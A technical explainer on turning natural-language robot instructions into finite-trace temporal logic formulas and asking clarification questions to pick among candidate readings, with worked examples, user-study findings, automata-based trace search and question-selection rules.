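# Clarification questions generated from the differences between candidate task formulas

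## The instruction, the candidate formulas and the person who must choose

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about how events follow one another, such as "this condition always holds", "this event eventually happens" or "this stays true until that does". Engineers check hardware and software against LTL formulas, and roboticists use them to describe tasks. People give instructions in ordinary sentences, so a translator, now often a language model, has to turn each sentence into a formula. Even a short instruction may yield several formulas that all seem reasonable but mean different things. The program then asks the person a clarification question, which is meant to identify the right formula. The person usually can't read logic, so the program has to work out how the formulas differ and ask about the difference in a form the person can understand.

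A household robot could interpret the instruction "Don't enter the kitchen until you have charged" in at least four ways, even though it sounds clear.

### Traces and operators

A trace is a sequence of time steps, each listing which basic facts are true at that step. If k means "in the kitchen" and c means "charging", the trace {}; {c}; {k} describes a robot that is neither in the kitchen nor charging at the first step, is charging at the second and is in the kitchen at the third. A formula accepts a trace if the formula is true at the trace's first step, and rejects the trace otherwise.

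The original LTL is defined over infinite traces, which suits a server that should never stop. A robot's errand ends, so we use LTLf, the version of the logic for finite traces. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) defines "next" and "until" for finite traces as in the table below. "Eventually" and "always" are defined from "until", and weak until is shorthand for a combination of two other operators. The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then".

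| Operator | True at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X a (next) | there is a next step, and a is true at it | X c accepts {}; {c} |
| F a (eventually) | a is true at this step or some later one | F k accepts {}; {}; {k} |
| G a (always) | a is true at this step and all later ones | G ¬k accepts {}; {c}; {} |
| a U b (until) | b is true at this step or some later one, and a is true at every step from this one up to just before it | ¬k U c accepts {}; {c}; {k} |
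| a W b (weak until) | a U b is true, or G a is | ¬k W c accepts {}; {}; {} |

In LTLf, X a is false at the last step of a trace for every formula a, because no next step exists. So ¬X c is true there and X ¬c is false, although the two formulas are equivalent in LTL.

U also fits the English word "until" less well than its name suggests. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the household rule "not(cookie) until homework-done" as an example of the operator. Most parents would say that a child who does no homework and eats no cookie has obeyed the rule, but the formula is false in that case because a U b is false whenever b never happens. The operator also doesn't constrain a at the moment when b becomes true, so a may stop holding then or continue to hold.

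### Four readings of one sentence

Suppose the translator returns these four candidate formulas, that is, formulas that it offers as readings of the instruction.

| Candidate | What a trace must contain for the formula to accept it |
|---|---|
| φ1 = ¬k U c | The robot charges at some step, and is out of the kitchen at every earlier step. |
| φ2 = (¬k U c) ∨ G ¬k | The same as φ1, or else the robot stays out of the kitchen throughout. Charging is optional. |
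| φ3 = ¬k U (c ∧ F k) | The robot charges, is out of the kitchen before that, and is in the kitchen at the charging step or later. A visit is compulsory. |
| φ4 = ¬k U (c ∧ ¬k) | The robot charges at a step when it is outside the kitchen, and has not been in the kitchen before. |

All four candidates accept {}; {c}; {k}, in which the robot charges and then enters the kitchen, and reject {k}; {c}, in which it enters the kitchen first. These are probably the two behaviours anyone would think of when checking a translation, but they don't distinguish the candidates. The candidates differ in less obvious cases, when the robot has no reason to enter the kitchen that day or when the charger is in the kitchen. A distinguishing trace is one that at least one candidate accepts and at least one other rejects.

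The intended formula accepts exactly the behaviours that the person would accept, and it may not be on the list. None of the four candidates requires the robot to charge again before a second visit, so a person who meant the rule to cover every visit will find no match. A person who meant "fully charged" will find no match either, and no formula built from k and c alone could express that meaning, because c records only whether the robot is charging. For example, a robot that touches the dock for one step and then rolls into the kitchen satisfies φ1, φ2 and φ3, and also φ4 if the dock is outside the kitchen.

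### Where the candidates come from, and what depends on the choice

The easiest way to get several formulas is to ask the same language model several times. Beam search produces several in a single run by keeping a handful of high-scoring outputs instead of just one. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, add two methods: asking differently trained models and mutating one formula. They suggest about four candidates as a default. They prefer mutations based on confusions that researchers have observed in people, because random edits mostly produce formulas that nobody would mean.

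*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of such rules, and several fit the kitchen example. One rule drops half of a conjunction. Applying it to c ∧ F k in φ3, or to c ∧ ¬k in φ4, gives φ1. Another rule pulls an F out of the right-hand side of an until, which turns φ3 into (¬k U c) ∧ F k. This formula is equivalent to φ3, so it isn't a fifth candidate. The robot stays out of the kitchen until it charges, so any visit has to come at the charging step or later, as φ3 already requires. A program that generates candidates by rewriting has to discard such duplicates before it asks anyone a question.

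Language models make errors of their own. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models* (2026) lists the errors in a set of failed translations. Part of the requirement was missing 32 times, a basic fact was formulated wrongly 29 times, the formula could be true for a behaviour that violates the requirement 23 times, and an expected temporal operator was absent 18 times (one translation could count under several headings). If the model omits the same phrase from every candidate, comparing the candidates will not reveal the omission.

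The choice matters because a system given the formula will follow it exactly as written. Some reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, earn that reward when their behaviour satisfies a formula. A learner given φ1 will go and charge even on a day with no kitchen errand, since it earns nothing otherwise. With φ3, the learner must visit the kitchen, the one room that the person was trying to restrict. With φ4, in a home whose only charger is in the kitchen, no behaviour satisfies the formula, so the learner never earns the reward. The program doesn't crash in any of these cases. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, makes the same point about synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from a formula. Given a well-formed but incorrect formula, synthesis produces a system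 that does what the formula specifies, whether or not anybody wanted that.

### Why not just show the formulas?

People misread LTL, including people who have studied it, so printing all four candidate formulas and letting the person pick one is not a reliable shortcut.

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) provides the main evidence, from four rounds of surveys over two years. In the first, 90 students on a university logic course wrote LTL questions and answered each other's. The team turned the most revealing questions into a survey and gave versions of it to 57 students the following year, to 29 researchers who had met LTL before, and to 11 students who talked through their reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a formula accepts a particular trace. Translating English into formulas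 had the highest error rates, at 47% in both student groups and 28% among the researchers. Translating formulas into English had error rates of 23% and 24% for the students and 15% for the researchers.

The most common error in writing formulas was the assumed "always", in which people left out a G and took the formula to apply at every step anyway. For example, they wrote G(x → y) where the sentence required G(x → G y). Every writing question had at least one answer with this error in every round. Someone could easily make the same assumption in the kitchen example and read φ1 as a rule about every visit when it governs only the first.

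The errors with U bear even more directly on these formulas. Half of the 57 students, nine of the 11 who talked aloud and two of the researchers treated U as weak until, and so missed its guarantee that the second condition eventually comes true. That guarantee is the difference between φ1 and φ2, so a person who misses it could sincerely approve φ1 while meaning φ2. A rarer misreading is that a U b requires a to stop being true when b becomes true. Under that reading, φ1 puts the robot in the kitchen at the charging step, which is the opposite of what φ4 requires.

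These students all came from one course at one university and answered questions about coloured lights and toy locomotives, so the exact percentages shouldn't be generalized far. The follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues adds five surveys with over 3,000 answers. One of these surveys went to attendees of a research symposium on finite-trace temporal logic, who are among the people who know the subject best. The table gives the share of wrong answers by task.

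| Group (respondents) | Judging a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course on self-programming agents, 2023 (22) | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Same course, 2024 (18) | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium researchers (24) | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students, before the LTL lecture (31) | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Embedded-systems students, after it (24) | 20% | 39% | 63% |

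The groups answered different sets of questions, so comparing one row with another is risky. In every row, traces are easiest, describing comes next and writing is hardest. Some of the gap arises because a trace question has only two possible answers, so a blind guess is right half the time, while nobody arrives at a correct formula by guessing. The gap is still large, and the order is the same for experts and beginners.

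By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 multiple-choice questions in Prasad and colleagues' online tutor and got 530 wrong (23.44%). The most common mistake was again the assumed "always", which accounted for 28.68% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on the tutor, which gives learners more questions on what they have recently got wrong. *Right or Wrong* (2024), a study of novices writing software models, found that about 15% of their temporal-logic submissions were too permissive, against around 7% in simpler logics. A formula that is too permissive allows behaviour its writer meant to forbid, which is a serious error when the instruction starts with "don't".

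### Would English versions help?

The symbols may be the whole problem, in which case the program should show a back-translation of each candidate, meaning an ordinary-language sentence generated from the formula. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested a similar idea using signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL in which the basic facts are comparisons between measured quantities and the operators have time limits. The 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal-methods research groups; 13 counted as familiar with formal methods. Each participant looked at 30 specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid and decided whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They could answer "valid", "invalid because no plan can satisfy it" or "invalid because the team could still lose".

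Mean accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 33% for picking at random among the three answers. Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore probably weren't the only cause of the errors. Better English might still help, since the text translated the formulas symbol by symbol and a well-written sentence might be easier to understand.

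The pattern of the mistakes is more worrying than the average. People answered "valid" more often than not, both for valid specifications and for those under which the team could lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan, found it and stopped. Someone who checks φ1 this way will picture the robot charging and then going into the kitchen, see that the formula allows it, and approve. They would approve any of the four candidates for the same reason, since all four allow that plan. Asking people how sure they are wouldn't fix this, because confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers, with no significant difference among participants who knew formal methods.

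When the same team reanalysed the trace judgements from *Little Tricky Logic*, they found signs of a similar bias, in that people had more trouble recognising that a trace violates a formula than confirming that one satisfies it. So having people judge single behaviours doesn't fully solve the problem. But a clarification question is easier than these survey tasks, because the person only has to compare a behaviour with what they want, not with a formula. None of these studies measured how well people do that.

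Roy and Huang base their method on the argument that a non-expert can't be expected to assess whether a formula precisely captures their intentions, but can say whether a given run of the system is acceptable. Their experiments used a simulated teacher, so they assumed this about people without testing it.

The program narrows down the candidates in a loop. It first computes a difference between them, for instance that φ2 accepts a robot that neither charges nor enters the kitchen, while φ1 rejects it. Four candidates usually differ in more than one way, so the program chooses which difference to ask about. It can ask a demonstration question, which shows a behaviour and asks whether it is acceptable, or shows several and asks which one is. It can also ask a verbal question, which states the difference in words, such as "If the robot never needs the kitchen, does it still have to charge?"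 The program then removes the candidates that the answer rules out and repeats these steps until the remaining candidates all mean the same thing. If no candidates are left, the translator has to start over.

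## What it means for two formulas to differ

The person cares about what the robot may do, so the program compares the candidates by the traces they accept and ignores how they are written. The language L(φ) of a formula φ is the set of traces that φ accepts. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024), which extends finite-trace logics to infinite traces, counts only traces with at least one step. Roy and Huang also admit the empty trace. In one of their runs, the correct formula was G F a and the learner returned F G a. On any finite trace with at least one step, both formulas require a to be true at the last step, so they differ only on the empty trace.

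φ1 and φ2 already disagree on the empty trace, since a robot that takes no steps is never in the kitchen and φ2 asks for nothing more. But nobody can show a person a behaviour with nothing in it, so for clarification questions only non-empty traces should count.

### Four ways two languages can relate

Two formulas φ and ψ have two one-sided differences. L(φ) ∖ L(ψ) contains the traces that φ accepts and ψ rejects, and L(ψ) ∖ L(φ) contains the reverse. Their union is the symmetric difference, L(φ) △ L(ψ), the set of all traces that distinguish the two formulas. If each formula accepts at least one trace, there are four cases.

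| Case | L(φ) ∖ L(ψ) | L(ψ) ∖ L(φ) | Traces both accept | What the program can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | empty | empty | all of them | Nothing. It discards one formula. |
| Containment, φ inside ψ | empty | not empty | all of L(φ) | Whether an extra behaviour that ψ allows is acceptable |
| Partial overlap | not empty | not empty | some | About a behaviour from either side, or one from each |
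| Disjointness | not empty | not empty | none | About any behaviour that either formula accepts |

With containment, every question has the form "is this all right too?" A yes rules out the stricter formula and a no rules out the looser one. With partial overlap, the program can show two behaviours, each accepted by only one of the formulas. The person may accept both or reject both, and either answer rules out both formulas.

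Two formulas are disjoint if no trace satisfies both, and such formulas are the easiest to tell apart. Suppose the translator dropped the second half of the kitchen instruction and returned G ¬k, "never enter the kitchen". That formula is disjoint from φ3, which requires a visit, so any ordinary successful run will distinguish them. No two of the four kitchen candidates are disjoint.

Logic tutors already use these relations as feedback. *Iltis* (2021) describes a web-based tutor that can show students an assignment of truth values on which their formula and a correct one disagree. In exercises on graph queries, it can also show whether they have selected a subset or a superset of the right nodes. Prasad and colleagues' tutor also gives a concrete example, together with the relation between the learner's answer and the correct one. Unlike these tutors, a clarification program doesn't have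 the correct formula, so it has to ask the user.

### Different text and different meaning

φ2 is (¬k U c) ∨ G ¬k. The formula ¬(¬c U (k ∧ ¬c)) looks nothing like it, but the two are equivalent. Both reject a trace exactly when it has a step at which the robot is in the kitchen, isn't charging and hasn't charged before. On the other hand, ¬k U c and ¬k W c differ by a single symbol and are not equivalent. The first is φ1, the second is shorthand for φ2, and the trace {} separates them.

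Comparing formulas as text therefore produces errors in both directions. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) rejects exact matching for this reason in signal temporal logic, and adds that equivalence is hard to determine in that logic because formulas combine real-valued quantities, time intervals and nested operators. LTLf has neither real-valued quantities nor time intervals, and equivalence is decidable. Even so, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* used both logical equivalence and structural matching in one study. The researchers accepted any logically equivalent version when judging whether each of 450 generated formulas was correct. But their self-consistency score, which measures how reliably a model returns the same formula, required the structure to match exactly, apart from two exceptions. A model that produced φ2 in one trial and the equivalent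 formula written with negation in the next would look inconsistent on that score.

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, measured how often formulas that differ in text also differ in meaning. They ran four language-model generators on each requirement and compared the resulting formulas. For 98 robot instructions averaging nine words, all four formulas had the same text in 84.7% of cases and the same meaning in 86.7%. For 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, averaging 273 words, the figures were 23.1% and 25.0%. So when language models produce formulas with different text, the formulas usually differ in meaning too. Formulas that differ only in text are far more common when a program enumerates formulas systematically, as Roy and Huang's does. Their program discarded an average of 12 to 20 equivalent candidates per run, depending on the order of comparison.

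### The kitchen candidates compared

| Trace | What the robot does | φ1 | φ2 | φ3 | φ4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {} | Neither charges nor enters the kitchen | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| {c} | Charges outside the kitchen and never goes in | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| {c,k} | Charges in the kitchen | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| {c}; {k} | Charges, then enters the kitchen | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
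| {k}; {c} | Enters the kitchen, then charges | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Only the first three rows can serve as questions, and they show how the candidates relate to one another. φ2 is φ1 with an alternative added, so L(φ1) lies inside L(φ2). φ2 also accepts {}, which φ1 rejects. φ3 and φ4 each add a condition to the charging step of φ1, so L(φ3) and L(φ4) both lie inside L(φ1). These two languages overlap, since both contain {c}; {k}, but neither contains the other, because only φ4 accepts {c} and only φ3 accepts {c,k}.

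A longer trace wouldn't produce a sixth row, because no trace satisfies φ1 while violating both φ3 and φ4. If φ1 accepts a trace, φ3 also accepts it when the robot is in the kitchen at the first charging step, and φ4 accepts it otherwise. So φ1 accepts exactly the traces that φ3 or φ4 accepts. If the program asks about one behaviour at a time, a person who means φ1 must answer at least two questions to rule out both φ3 and φ4.

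Short traces can also misrepresent how two languages relate. Saha and colleagues measure difference in meaning by Jaccard distance, which is the number of traces that exactly one of two formulas accepts divided by the number that at least one accepts. They compute it on traces up to a fixed length. With one-step traces only, φ3 accepts {c,k} and φ4 accepts {c}, so the distance is 1, as if the two languages had no traces in common. With two-step traces included, φ3 accepts eight traces and φ4 accepts six. They share two, so the distance falls to 10/12, or about 0.83. To deal with this, Saha and colleagues raise the length limit until the distance stabilizes.

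### Finding a distinguishing trace with automata

A person can find these traces by hand for four short formulas, but a program needs a procedure that either finds a trace or proves that none exists.

One such procedure uses deterministic finite automata. An automaton of this kind reads a trace one step at a time, is always in exactly one of finitely many states, and accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. Every LTLf formula has an automaton with the same language. The one for φ1 needs three states:

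- In "waiting", the robot has neither charged nor entered the kitchen. The automaton starts here and stays here when it reads {}.
- In "done", the robot has charged in time. Any step that contains c leads here from "waiting".
- In "broken", the robot has entered the kitchen too early. The step {k} leads here from "waiting".

The automaton never leaves "done" or "broken", and only "done" is accepting. The automaton for φ2 has the same states and moves, and differs only in that "waiting" is also accepting.

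The product automaton runs both machines on the same trace, so each of its states is a pair of states, one from each machine. Roy and Huang make a pair accepting when exactly one of its two states is accepting. Any path from the start to an accepting pair gives a distinguishing trace, and if no such path exists, the formulas are equivalent. For φ1 and φ2, the only accepting pair is ("waiting", "waiting"), and the shortest non-empty path to it gives the trace {}.

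The same product can identify which of the four cases applies if the accepting pairs are chosen differently. The program tests for one of the one-sided differences by looking for pairs in which the first machine accepts and the second rejects, and for overlap by looking for pairs in which both accept. A general satisfiability checker can also do these tests, by checking whether any trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ, ψ ∧ ¬φ or φ ∧ ψ. *LTLf satisfiability checking* (2014) gives a method that builds states as it needs them and stops at the first success. It searches depth-first, following one path as far as it goes before trying another, so the first trace it finds may be longer than necessary.

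### Finding a shortest trace by progression

Roy and Huang's own program avoids building complete automata. It uses formula progression, which reads one step of a trace and rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. A basic fact becomes true or false, depending on whether the step contains it. "And" and "or" pass the rewriting on to both sides. Until has this rule, where prog(φ, s) is φ rewritten after step s:

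prog(a U b, s) = prog(b, s) ∨ (prog(a, s) ∧ (a U b))

In words, either b holds now, or a holds now and a U b still has to come true. Each formula also has an end value, which is 1 if the formula is true when there is nothing left to read and 0 if it is false. The end value of a U b is 0 because b never held, and the end value of G a is 1 because nothing is left that could violate it.

The search starts from the pair of candidates and tries every possible next step. It is breadth-first, so it tries all one-step traces before any two-step trace, and it stops as soon as the end values of a pair differ. It visits each pair only once and drops any pair whose two formulas have become identical, since no continuation can separate them. With two basic facts there are four possible steps, which lead from (φ1, φ2) to these pairs.

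| Step read | φ1 becomes | φ2 becomes | End values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {} | φ1 | φ2 | 0 and 1 | {} distinguishes them |
| {c} | true | true | 1 and 1 | identical, dropped |
| {k} | false | false | 0 and 0 | identical, dropped |
| {c,k} | true | true | 1 and 1 | identical, dropped |

In the first row, c is false and ¬k is true, so ¬k U c becomes false ∨ (true ∧ (¬k U c)), which simplifies to φ1. G ¬k stays the same, so φ2 doesn't change either.

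The first row can lead to a wrong result. Roy and Huang's algorithm tests the starting pair before it reads anything, finds end values 0 and 1, and returns the empty trace. A programmer who wants a non-empty trace might skip that test. But {} leads back to the starting pair, which the search has already marked as visited, so the program would never test it. Since the other three steps lead to identical formulas, the search would run out of pairs and the program would wrongly report that φ1 and φ2 are equivalent. To avoid this, the program has to compare end values every time it reads a step, before it checks whether it has seen the pair. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) defines progression for non-empty traces, and its automata accept on moves between states, so an accepted trace always has at least one step.

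The search is breadth-first, so it returns a shortest trace. When several traces tie for shortest, the order in which the program lists the possible steps determines which one it returns. For example, {c} and {c,k} each separate φ3 from φ4 in one step, so this arbitrary order determines whether the person sees a robot charging in the hall or in the kitchen.

Both methods scale badly in the worst case. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* describes translating a formula into a deterministic automaton as a first stage that takes little computation, followed by two subset constructions, in which sets of old states become the new states. One such construction can turn n states into 2ⁿ, so two in a row can produce a number of states doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Progression may also visit a doubly exponential number of pairs. For φ1 alone, Roy and Huang's bound allows 2³² progressed formulas,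 over four billion, but the search reaches only three: φ1, true and false.

Their experiments first used a fixed pool of at most 5,000 short traces, which settled most comparisons, and ran the full search only for the rest. Replacing progression with automata in the full search made runs at most 13% longer. They also capped the search at 100,000 pairs. A search that reaches a cap like this has found no distinguishing trace but hasn't shown that the formulas are equivalent, so a program that discards a candidate at that point may discard the right one.

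### Differences that cannot occur in this house

So far any sequence of steps counts as a trace, including ones the robot could never produce. Roy and Huang also define equivalence relative to an environment, which they represent as a map of states and the possible moves between them. Two formulas are equivalent relative to the environment if no feasible trace lies in their symmetric difference. The search then tracks the robot's place on the map as well as the two progressed formulas, and follows only moves the map allows.

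Suppose the charger is in the hall. Then no feasible step contains both c and k. φ1 and φ4 differ only when the first charging step is in the kitchen, so they are equivalent in this house. φ3 now lies inside φ4 instead of only overlapping it. Roy and Huang's learner would keep whichever of φ1 and φ4 was its current hypothesis and discard the other without asking a question.

Sometimes that does no harm. In the simulated taxi environment, "the passenger is eventually delivered" and "the passenger is picked up and later delivered" agree on every feasible trace, because a taxi can't deliver someone it never picked up. But a charger's owner can easily move it to the kitchen. If the program kept φ1 and the person meant φ4, the robot will then drive into the kitchen to charge. If it kept φ4 and the person meant φ1, no behaviour satisfies the formula any more.

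The experiments suggest that this could happen often. All 80 environment runs that compared every rival ended with a formula equivalent to the target in that environment, and Roy and Huang count them all as successes. Only 30 ended with the target formula itself. Some of the other 50 formulas may be equivalent to the target in every environment, but others, like the taxi formula, agree with it only because of the map.

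There is still a good case for postponing the question. It concerns something that can't currently happen in the person's home, so they may never have thought about it and may answer carelessly. The program can keep both formulas, record the assumption that no step contains both c and k, and ask only if the map changes. This works only if the robot learns that the charger has moved before its next trip, because by the time it observes c and k together, it is already charging in the kitchen. If the robot won't be told that the charger has moved, the program should ask at the start.

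The map also has to be complete. If the program has only a sample of the feasible traces, finding no difference in that sample doesn't prove that the formulas are equivalent. Roy and Huang tested this on 135 final formulas that were wrong for their environment. Sixty random runs per formula exposed three of them, and 300 runs per formula exposed 21.

### One candidate against all the others

With more than two candidates, the program can compare them in pairs or compare each one with all the others. NeuroSTAR, Saha and colleagues' system, takes the second approach and builds two difference automata for each candidate. Uᵢ accepts the traces that only candidate i accepts, and Vᵢ accepts the traces that candidate i rejects and at least one other candidate accepts.

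In the kitchen example, φ2 accepts everything the other formulas accept, so U₁, U₃, U₄ and V₂ are empty. U₂ contains the traces in which the robot neither charges nor enters the kitchen. V₁ contains {}, V₃ contains {} and {c}, and V₄ contains {} and {c,k}. Every distinguishing trace appears in at least one V, since some candidate must reject it while another accepts it. But V₃ doesn't show that only φ2 accepts {} while φ1, φ2 and φ4 all accept {c}. To find which candidates an answer would remove, a program still has to run each trace through each formula.

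In the benchmark experiments, NeuroSTAR takes up to five traces of at most five steps from each automaton, chosen to use as many of its transitions as possible. It then uses language models to judge which traces the writer of the requirement would accept, without asking the writer. One panel decides whether a candidate formula should keep the traces that only it accepts, another decides whether it should add the traces that it misses, and the generators revise their formulas in response. In the experiments, a single model, Kimi K2.5, served as both panels, and two of the four generators were the same model at different randomness settings.

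Saha and colleagues argue, plausibly, that judging one concrete trace is easier for a language model than writing a complete formula. But the judge, like the generators, has only the sentence, so if the sentence has two readings, it can't determine which one the writer meant. For example, "first go to A, then proceed to B" may or may not forbid visiting B beforehand. On two benchmarks that contain such sentences, NeuroSTAR matched the reference formula in 87.8% and 75.8% of cases. After Saha and colleagues removed those sentences and reworded seven others with unclear wording such as "there", it matched in 96.4% and 100% of cases. When a sentence is ambiguous in this way, a clarification program should ask the person about the trace.

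Humans took part only at the end of the study, when they judged traces that violated the finished formulas rather than traces from the difference automata. For each of 106 driving-law sections, two of the researchers decided whether one shortest violating trace also broke the law, and a third settled disagreements. The majority said it did in 89 cases (83.9%).

### The part of the formula that makes the difference

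A distinguishing trace shows that two candidates differ. To describe the difference in words, the program also needs the distinguishing subformula, the part of a formula where the candidates differ in a way that changes what they accept.

The obvious way to find the difference between two formulas is to align their syntax trees. A formula's syntax tree has its main operator at the top and the operands on branches below. The program starts at the top of both trees, moves down wherever the operators match and stops where they don't. φ1 and φ3 both have U at the top and ¬k on the left. On the right, φ1 has c and φ3 has c ∧ F k, so the added part is F k, "the robot is in the kitchen now or later". Comparing φ1 with φ4 in the same way gives ¬k as the added part.

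φ1 and φ2 need more care because their top operators are U and ∨, and a simple walk down the trees would report that everything differs. A program that looks for the smallest set of insertions, deletions and replacements will match φ1 with the left half of φ2 and report the addition of G ¬k.

An alignment finds where the text of two formulas differs, but the difference may not change their meaning. For example, ¬k U (F c) and k U (F c) are both equivalent to F c. If the robot charges at some point, F c is already true at the first step, so the left side of the until never has to hold. The alignment still reports ¬k against k, and a question about this difference would ask the person to choose between staying out of the kitchen and staying in it, even though both answers give the same rule.

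An edit to one part of a formula can also change the effect of another part. For example, one mutation rule in Prasad and colleagues' tutor inserts an F on the right of an until, which turns φ1 into ¬k U (F c). The alignment marks c and F c as the difference, so the program might ask whether the robot should charge now or later. But the edit removes the kitchen ban, so the new formula accepts {k}; {c}, the behaviour that the instruction most clearly forbids. The program should therefore check a question's wording against a distinguishing trace before asking it.

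Research on vacuity, the study of parts of a specification that have no effect, offers a way to test for such parts. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) informally defines a formula as vacuous in a part if replacing that part with any other formula never affects the formula's value. It also warns that the result can change when operators are added to the logic, because more replacements become possible. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues replace the part with a new basic fact x that may be true or false at any step. The part has no effect if the original formula implies the version with x, whatever values x takes. A program can test this in polynomial space by checking that no trace satisfies the original and violates the version with x. They prove this for infinite traces, but the argument carries over to finite ones. In ¬k U (F c), the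 part ¬k has no effect by this test, because x U (F c) is true whenever F c is.

The test misses some redundant parts. In c ∧ F c, the F c adds nothing, but replacing it with a false x makes the whole formula false. Fisman and colleagues' framework also covers replacements that weaken a formula. Replacing F c with true is one of these, and it leaves c, which is equivalent to the original.

For two candidates, the program can instead undo the reported edits one at a time and check after each whether the language has changed. If it hasn't, the program has to leave that edit undone while it tests the rest. Suppose the program compares φ1 with (¬k U (c ∧ F k)) ∧ F k, which contains the same requirement twice. Removing either F k alone doesn't change the language, so a program that restored each one before testing the next would wrongly treat both as irrelevant, even though {c} separates the two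 formulas. If the program removes the inner F k and leaves it out, removing the outer one does change the language. The outer F k is then the distinguishing subformula, and the program can ask whether the robot has to visit the kitchen at all.

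## Choosing which difference to ask about

The kitchen candidates differ on three behaviours: {}, {c} and {c,k}. A program that asks about one behaviour at a time has to choose which one to ask about first, because one answer may make the other questions unnecessary.

A question's split is the way its possible answers divide the remaining candidates into groups. When the program shows one trace and asks whether it is acceptable, one group contains the candidates that accept the trace and the other contains those that reject it. The answer removes the group that doesn't match it. Only φ2 accepts {}, so a yes to {} leaves one candidate and a no leaves three.

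### Three rules for choosing a trace

Under the likeliest-pair rule, the program takes the two candidates to which the translator assigns the highest probabilities and asks about any trace that separates them. This takes little computation, since one satisfiability check finds such a trace. LtlTalk, an earlier tool for robot instructions, uses this rule.

Under the even-split rule, the program checks every candidate against each trace and counts how many accept it and how many reject it. The smaller number is the fewest candidates the answer can remove, so the program picks the trace for which this number is largest. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, use this rule in their tool ARTEMIS.

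The information-gain rule also uses probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability that candidate i is the intended one. Entropy measures how uncertain the program still is, in bits:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is 0 when one candidate has all the probability and 2 when four candidates are equally likely. The expected information gain of a trace t is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer, where r stands for each possible answer:

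IG(t) = H(p) − Σᵣ P(r) · H(p after answer r)

If people never make mistakes, the formula for a yes/no question reduces to −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), where q is the total probability of the candidates that accept t. It reaches its maximum of one bit when q is one half. When the candidates are equally likely, the rule therefore picks the same traces as the even-split rule.

Suppose the translator's probabilities are 0.2 for φ1, 0.4 for φ2, 0.1 for φ3 and 0.3 for φ4. Their entropy is 1.85 bits.

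| Trace | Accepted by | Rejected by | q | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {} | φ2 | φ1, φ3, φ4 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| {c} | φ1, φ2, φ4 | φ3 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| {c,k} | φ1, φ2, φ3 | φ4 | 0.7 | 0.88 |

For {}, a yes has probability 0.4 and leaves no uncertainty. A no has probability 0.6 and leaves φ1, φ3 and φ4 with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, an entropy of 1.46 bits. The expected entropy after the answer is therefore 0.6 × 1.46, or 0.88 bits, which is 0.97 bits less than the 1.85 bits before the question.

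The three rules give different results here. The most likely pair is φ2 and φ4, and both {} and {c,k} separate them, so the program could ask about either. The even-split rule ranks all the traces equally, because each removes one candidate in the worst case. Information gain is highest for {}. The program needs 1.9 questions on average if it asks about {}, then {c,k}, then {c}, and stops as soon as one candidate is left. It needs 2.5 if it asks in the order {c}, {c,k}, {}.

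The probabilities usually come from how often the translator produced each reading, which isn't the same as how likely this person is to mean it. A model that usually translates "until" as U will give φ1 a high probability for everyone. If the program keeps asking until one meaning remains, bad probabilities only lead to some extra questions. They do more harm if the program stops once a candidate's probability passes some threshold.

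All three rules look only one question ahead. *Interactive Set Discovery (2021)* explains that this is because finding the best complete tree of questions is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large set of candidates. The best tree also depends on whether the goal is a low average or a low maximum number of questions. *Information-theoretic User Interaction (2020)* instead chooses each question greedily, by how much it lowers the entropy.

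Using probabilities doesn't always help. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis (2025)* compared three ways of choosing questions within one tool: by the number of programs removed in the worst case, by the average number removed according to a model's predictions, and at random. The worst-case rule gave the best trade-off between rounds of questions and computing time, which the paper calls somewhat surprising. With four candidates, the choice of rule matters little because a program can try every order of questions.

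### How many questions it takes

Either answer about a distinguishing trace removes at least one candidate, so n candidates never need more than n − 1 questions. The likeliest-pair rule can take that many. For example, eight candidates might require the robot to charge within one step, within two steps, and so on up to eight. The program might compare neighbouring candidates, starting with a trace in which the robot first charges at step 2. A person who would allow eight steps says yes, which removes only "within one step", and then has to answer six more questions like it.

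Even splits need far fewer questions on this list. Four candidates accept a trace in which the robot first charges at step 5, and four reject it. The second question halves the remaining four, and the third leaves one. No method based on yes/no questions can do better in the worst case. With m questions there are at most 2ᵐ different sequences of answers, and each candidate needs its own sequence, so distinguishing n candidates takes at least log₂ n questions, rounded up. For 1,000 candidates that is 10 questions, compared with as many as 999 if the pairs are chosen badly.

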